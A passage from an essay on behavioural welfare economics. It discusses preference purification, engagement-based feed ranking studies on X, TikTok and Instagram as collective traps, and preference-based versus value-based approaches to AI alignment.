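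Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a household that picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake by any standard it would accept. But an economist can rank tariffs by price without knowing anything about the household's psychology, and no similar ranking exists for mugs or for apples and chocolate bars.

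The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended a version of preference purification, replied to their criticism, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) they acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that we can correct a person's preferences by asking whether her attitudes fit together, without supposing that she has a rational chooser inside. But this doesn't determine a price for the mug, because a student can make her two valuations agree by raising one or lowering the other. Researchers could let her decide which to change, as Nielsen and Rehbeck let people decide after showing them that their choices broke rules they had endorsed. Her answer might still depend on how the question was worded, which would raise the same problem again.

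Economists therefore have to choose between two appealing principles, which *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* calls consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence. Consumer sovereignty means deferring to what people choose. Normative context-independence means that what is good for people should not depend on irrelevant features of the situation, such as whether someone has already handed them the mug. If a student's choices do depend on such features, an economist has to either accept two values for the mug or overrule the student at least once.

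### What people click on and what they ask for

Social media companies treat behaviour as a sign of preference on a very large scale. Many rank posts by engagement, showing people the posts they are most likely to click on, share or answer. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well such ranking matches what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users read all the posts in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see posts like it.

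Users liked the engagement-ranked posts slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political posts among them 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the other set. The ranking favoured posts that expressed anger (0.47) and hostility to the other political side (0.24), and its political posts left users feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking. Time on the site was therefore a tolerable guide to what users wanted in general, but a bad guide to the political posts they wanted.

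Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same posts by what users said they wanted. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer posts from the other side. They contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other. Hostility towards the other side fell only when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts. Like Harsanyi, they got a more attractive result by adding a standard that users had not supplied. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to rearrange, so a company with millions of posts might be able to find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

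A later study compared X's ranking with people's general values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal). The values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

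Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they often reply to things they object to, and X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A woman who replies angrily to a post may therefore get more posts of the same kind, even though she wasn't expressing a preference for it. This explanation is plausible but not yet established, because the researchers did not test it experimentally and had usable records of such behaviour from only 149 people.

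### Using what one wishes did not exist

People can also have good reason to use a product that they wish nobody had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would have to be paid to give up an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much the student would have to be paid if the researchers were also asking the other participants at the student's university to leave. Finally, they asked whether the student would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants' accounts switched off, including the student's own. Students knew that the researchers might carry out their choices with real money. The table gives the averages for current users, from Bursztyn and colleagues' 2026 summary,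 *Product market traps in social media*.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student leaves, and others get offers to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

An economist who asked only the first question would conclude that TikTok was worth $55 a month to the average user. Answers to the last question suggest that the average user would be better off without it. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on their campus. When asked why they stayed, these users most often cited fear of missing out. The students put a clearly positive value on map apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, so the results can't be explained simply by hostility to technology or confusion about the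 questions.

The exact figures call for caution. According to the 2023 working paper, the researchers would switch off everyone's accounts only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants thought this about 45% likely for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform, which suggests that doubts about the shutdown did not produce the result. But when the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60% who put a negative value on having it on campus for four weeks. College students may also fear missing out more than older people do.

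Unlike Ann and Ben, these students may each know exactly what TikTok is like and correctly judge that leaving alone would be worse than staying. Neither full information nor more self-control would change that choice. The Facebook deactivation study could not measure what people would have gained if everyone had left together, because most of their friends stayed. The problem may extend beyond social media. In a survey from Bursztyn and colleagues' working paper, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of these brands.

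Researchers who train AI on human choices have a similar dispute. Developers often ask people which of two chatbot answers they prefer, then train the chatbot to give more answers of the preferred kind. In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised this "preferentist" approach to alignment, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that the approach assumes that preferences represent people's values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that fitting AI systems to preference data makes them safe. It reviews 94 papers on the subject and finds that most relied on preferences without defining values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems use "thick" models of value, which would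 record why people care about things and so distinguish friendship from a fad or an addiction. It notes that preferences alone cannot settle what counts as full information, but describes its own alternative as still mostly theoretical. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) is more concerned that AI systems change what people want, and would judge such changes partly by whether people endorse them on reflection. But these systems may also change what people endorse, so endorsement may not show that a change was good, just as the contented pig's lack of regret does not prove he chose well.

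### The case for keeping preferences

The obvious alternative to relying on people's preferences is to let someone else decide what is good for them, but that person may be wrong or have interests of their own. A company that stops counting clicks and instead decides which of its users' wants are authentic keeps all its power over them. Harsanyi rejected Moore's utilitarianism, which aims at states of mind supposedly good in themselves, partly because he could not see how anyone would prove that people ought to want those states if they did not.

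Choosing by preferences also lets people live together without agreeing about what is good. If one woman wants to spend her evenings in prayer and her neighbour wants to spend his at the cinema, the town can keep a place of worship and a cinema open without deciding whether prayer is worth more than films, as it might have to if it went by a list of goods. But some people want to stop their neighbours from praying or going to the cinema, and then the town needs something like Harsanyi's exclusion.

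The platform studies are evidence against treating behaviour as preference, but they don't show that we should stop consulting people. Milli and colleagues found the problem with political posts by asking users what they wanted to see. Bursztyn and colleagues found theirs by offering students a choice the market does not offer, because no one can buy a campus without TikTok. Harsanyi describes a vote with a similar structure. A thousand people support a measure and 800 oppose it, but voting is a nuisance. Each supporter can see that one more vote will almost certainly make no difference, so most stay at home and the measure fails. If their options included choosing one rule for all of them to follow, the same preferences would lead them to choose voting, and they would win by 1,000 to 800.

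Harsanyi also thought that people value being free to choose, apart from what they get by choosing. He used this to explain why morality should not regulate every minute of our lives, but it applies to officials as well. Suppose an official knows that the best lunch for a man is worth 10 to him and that the lunch he would choose is worth 8. If choosing freely is worth 3 to him, his own choice is worth 8 + 3 = 11, and the official should let him choose. If the lunch he would choose is poisonous and worth −50, she should stop him. Cases in between are harder because the answer depends on how much he values choosing for himself, which is another preference she has to find out.
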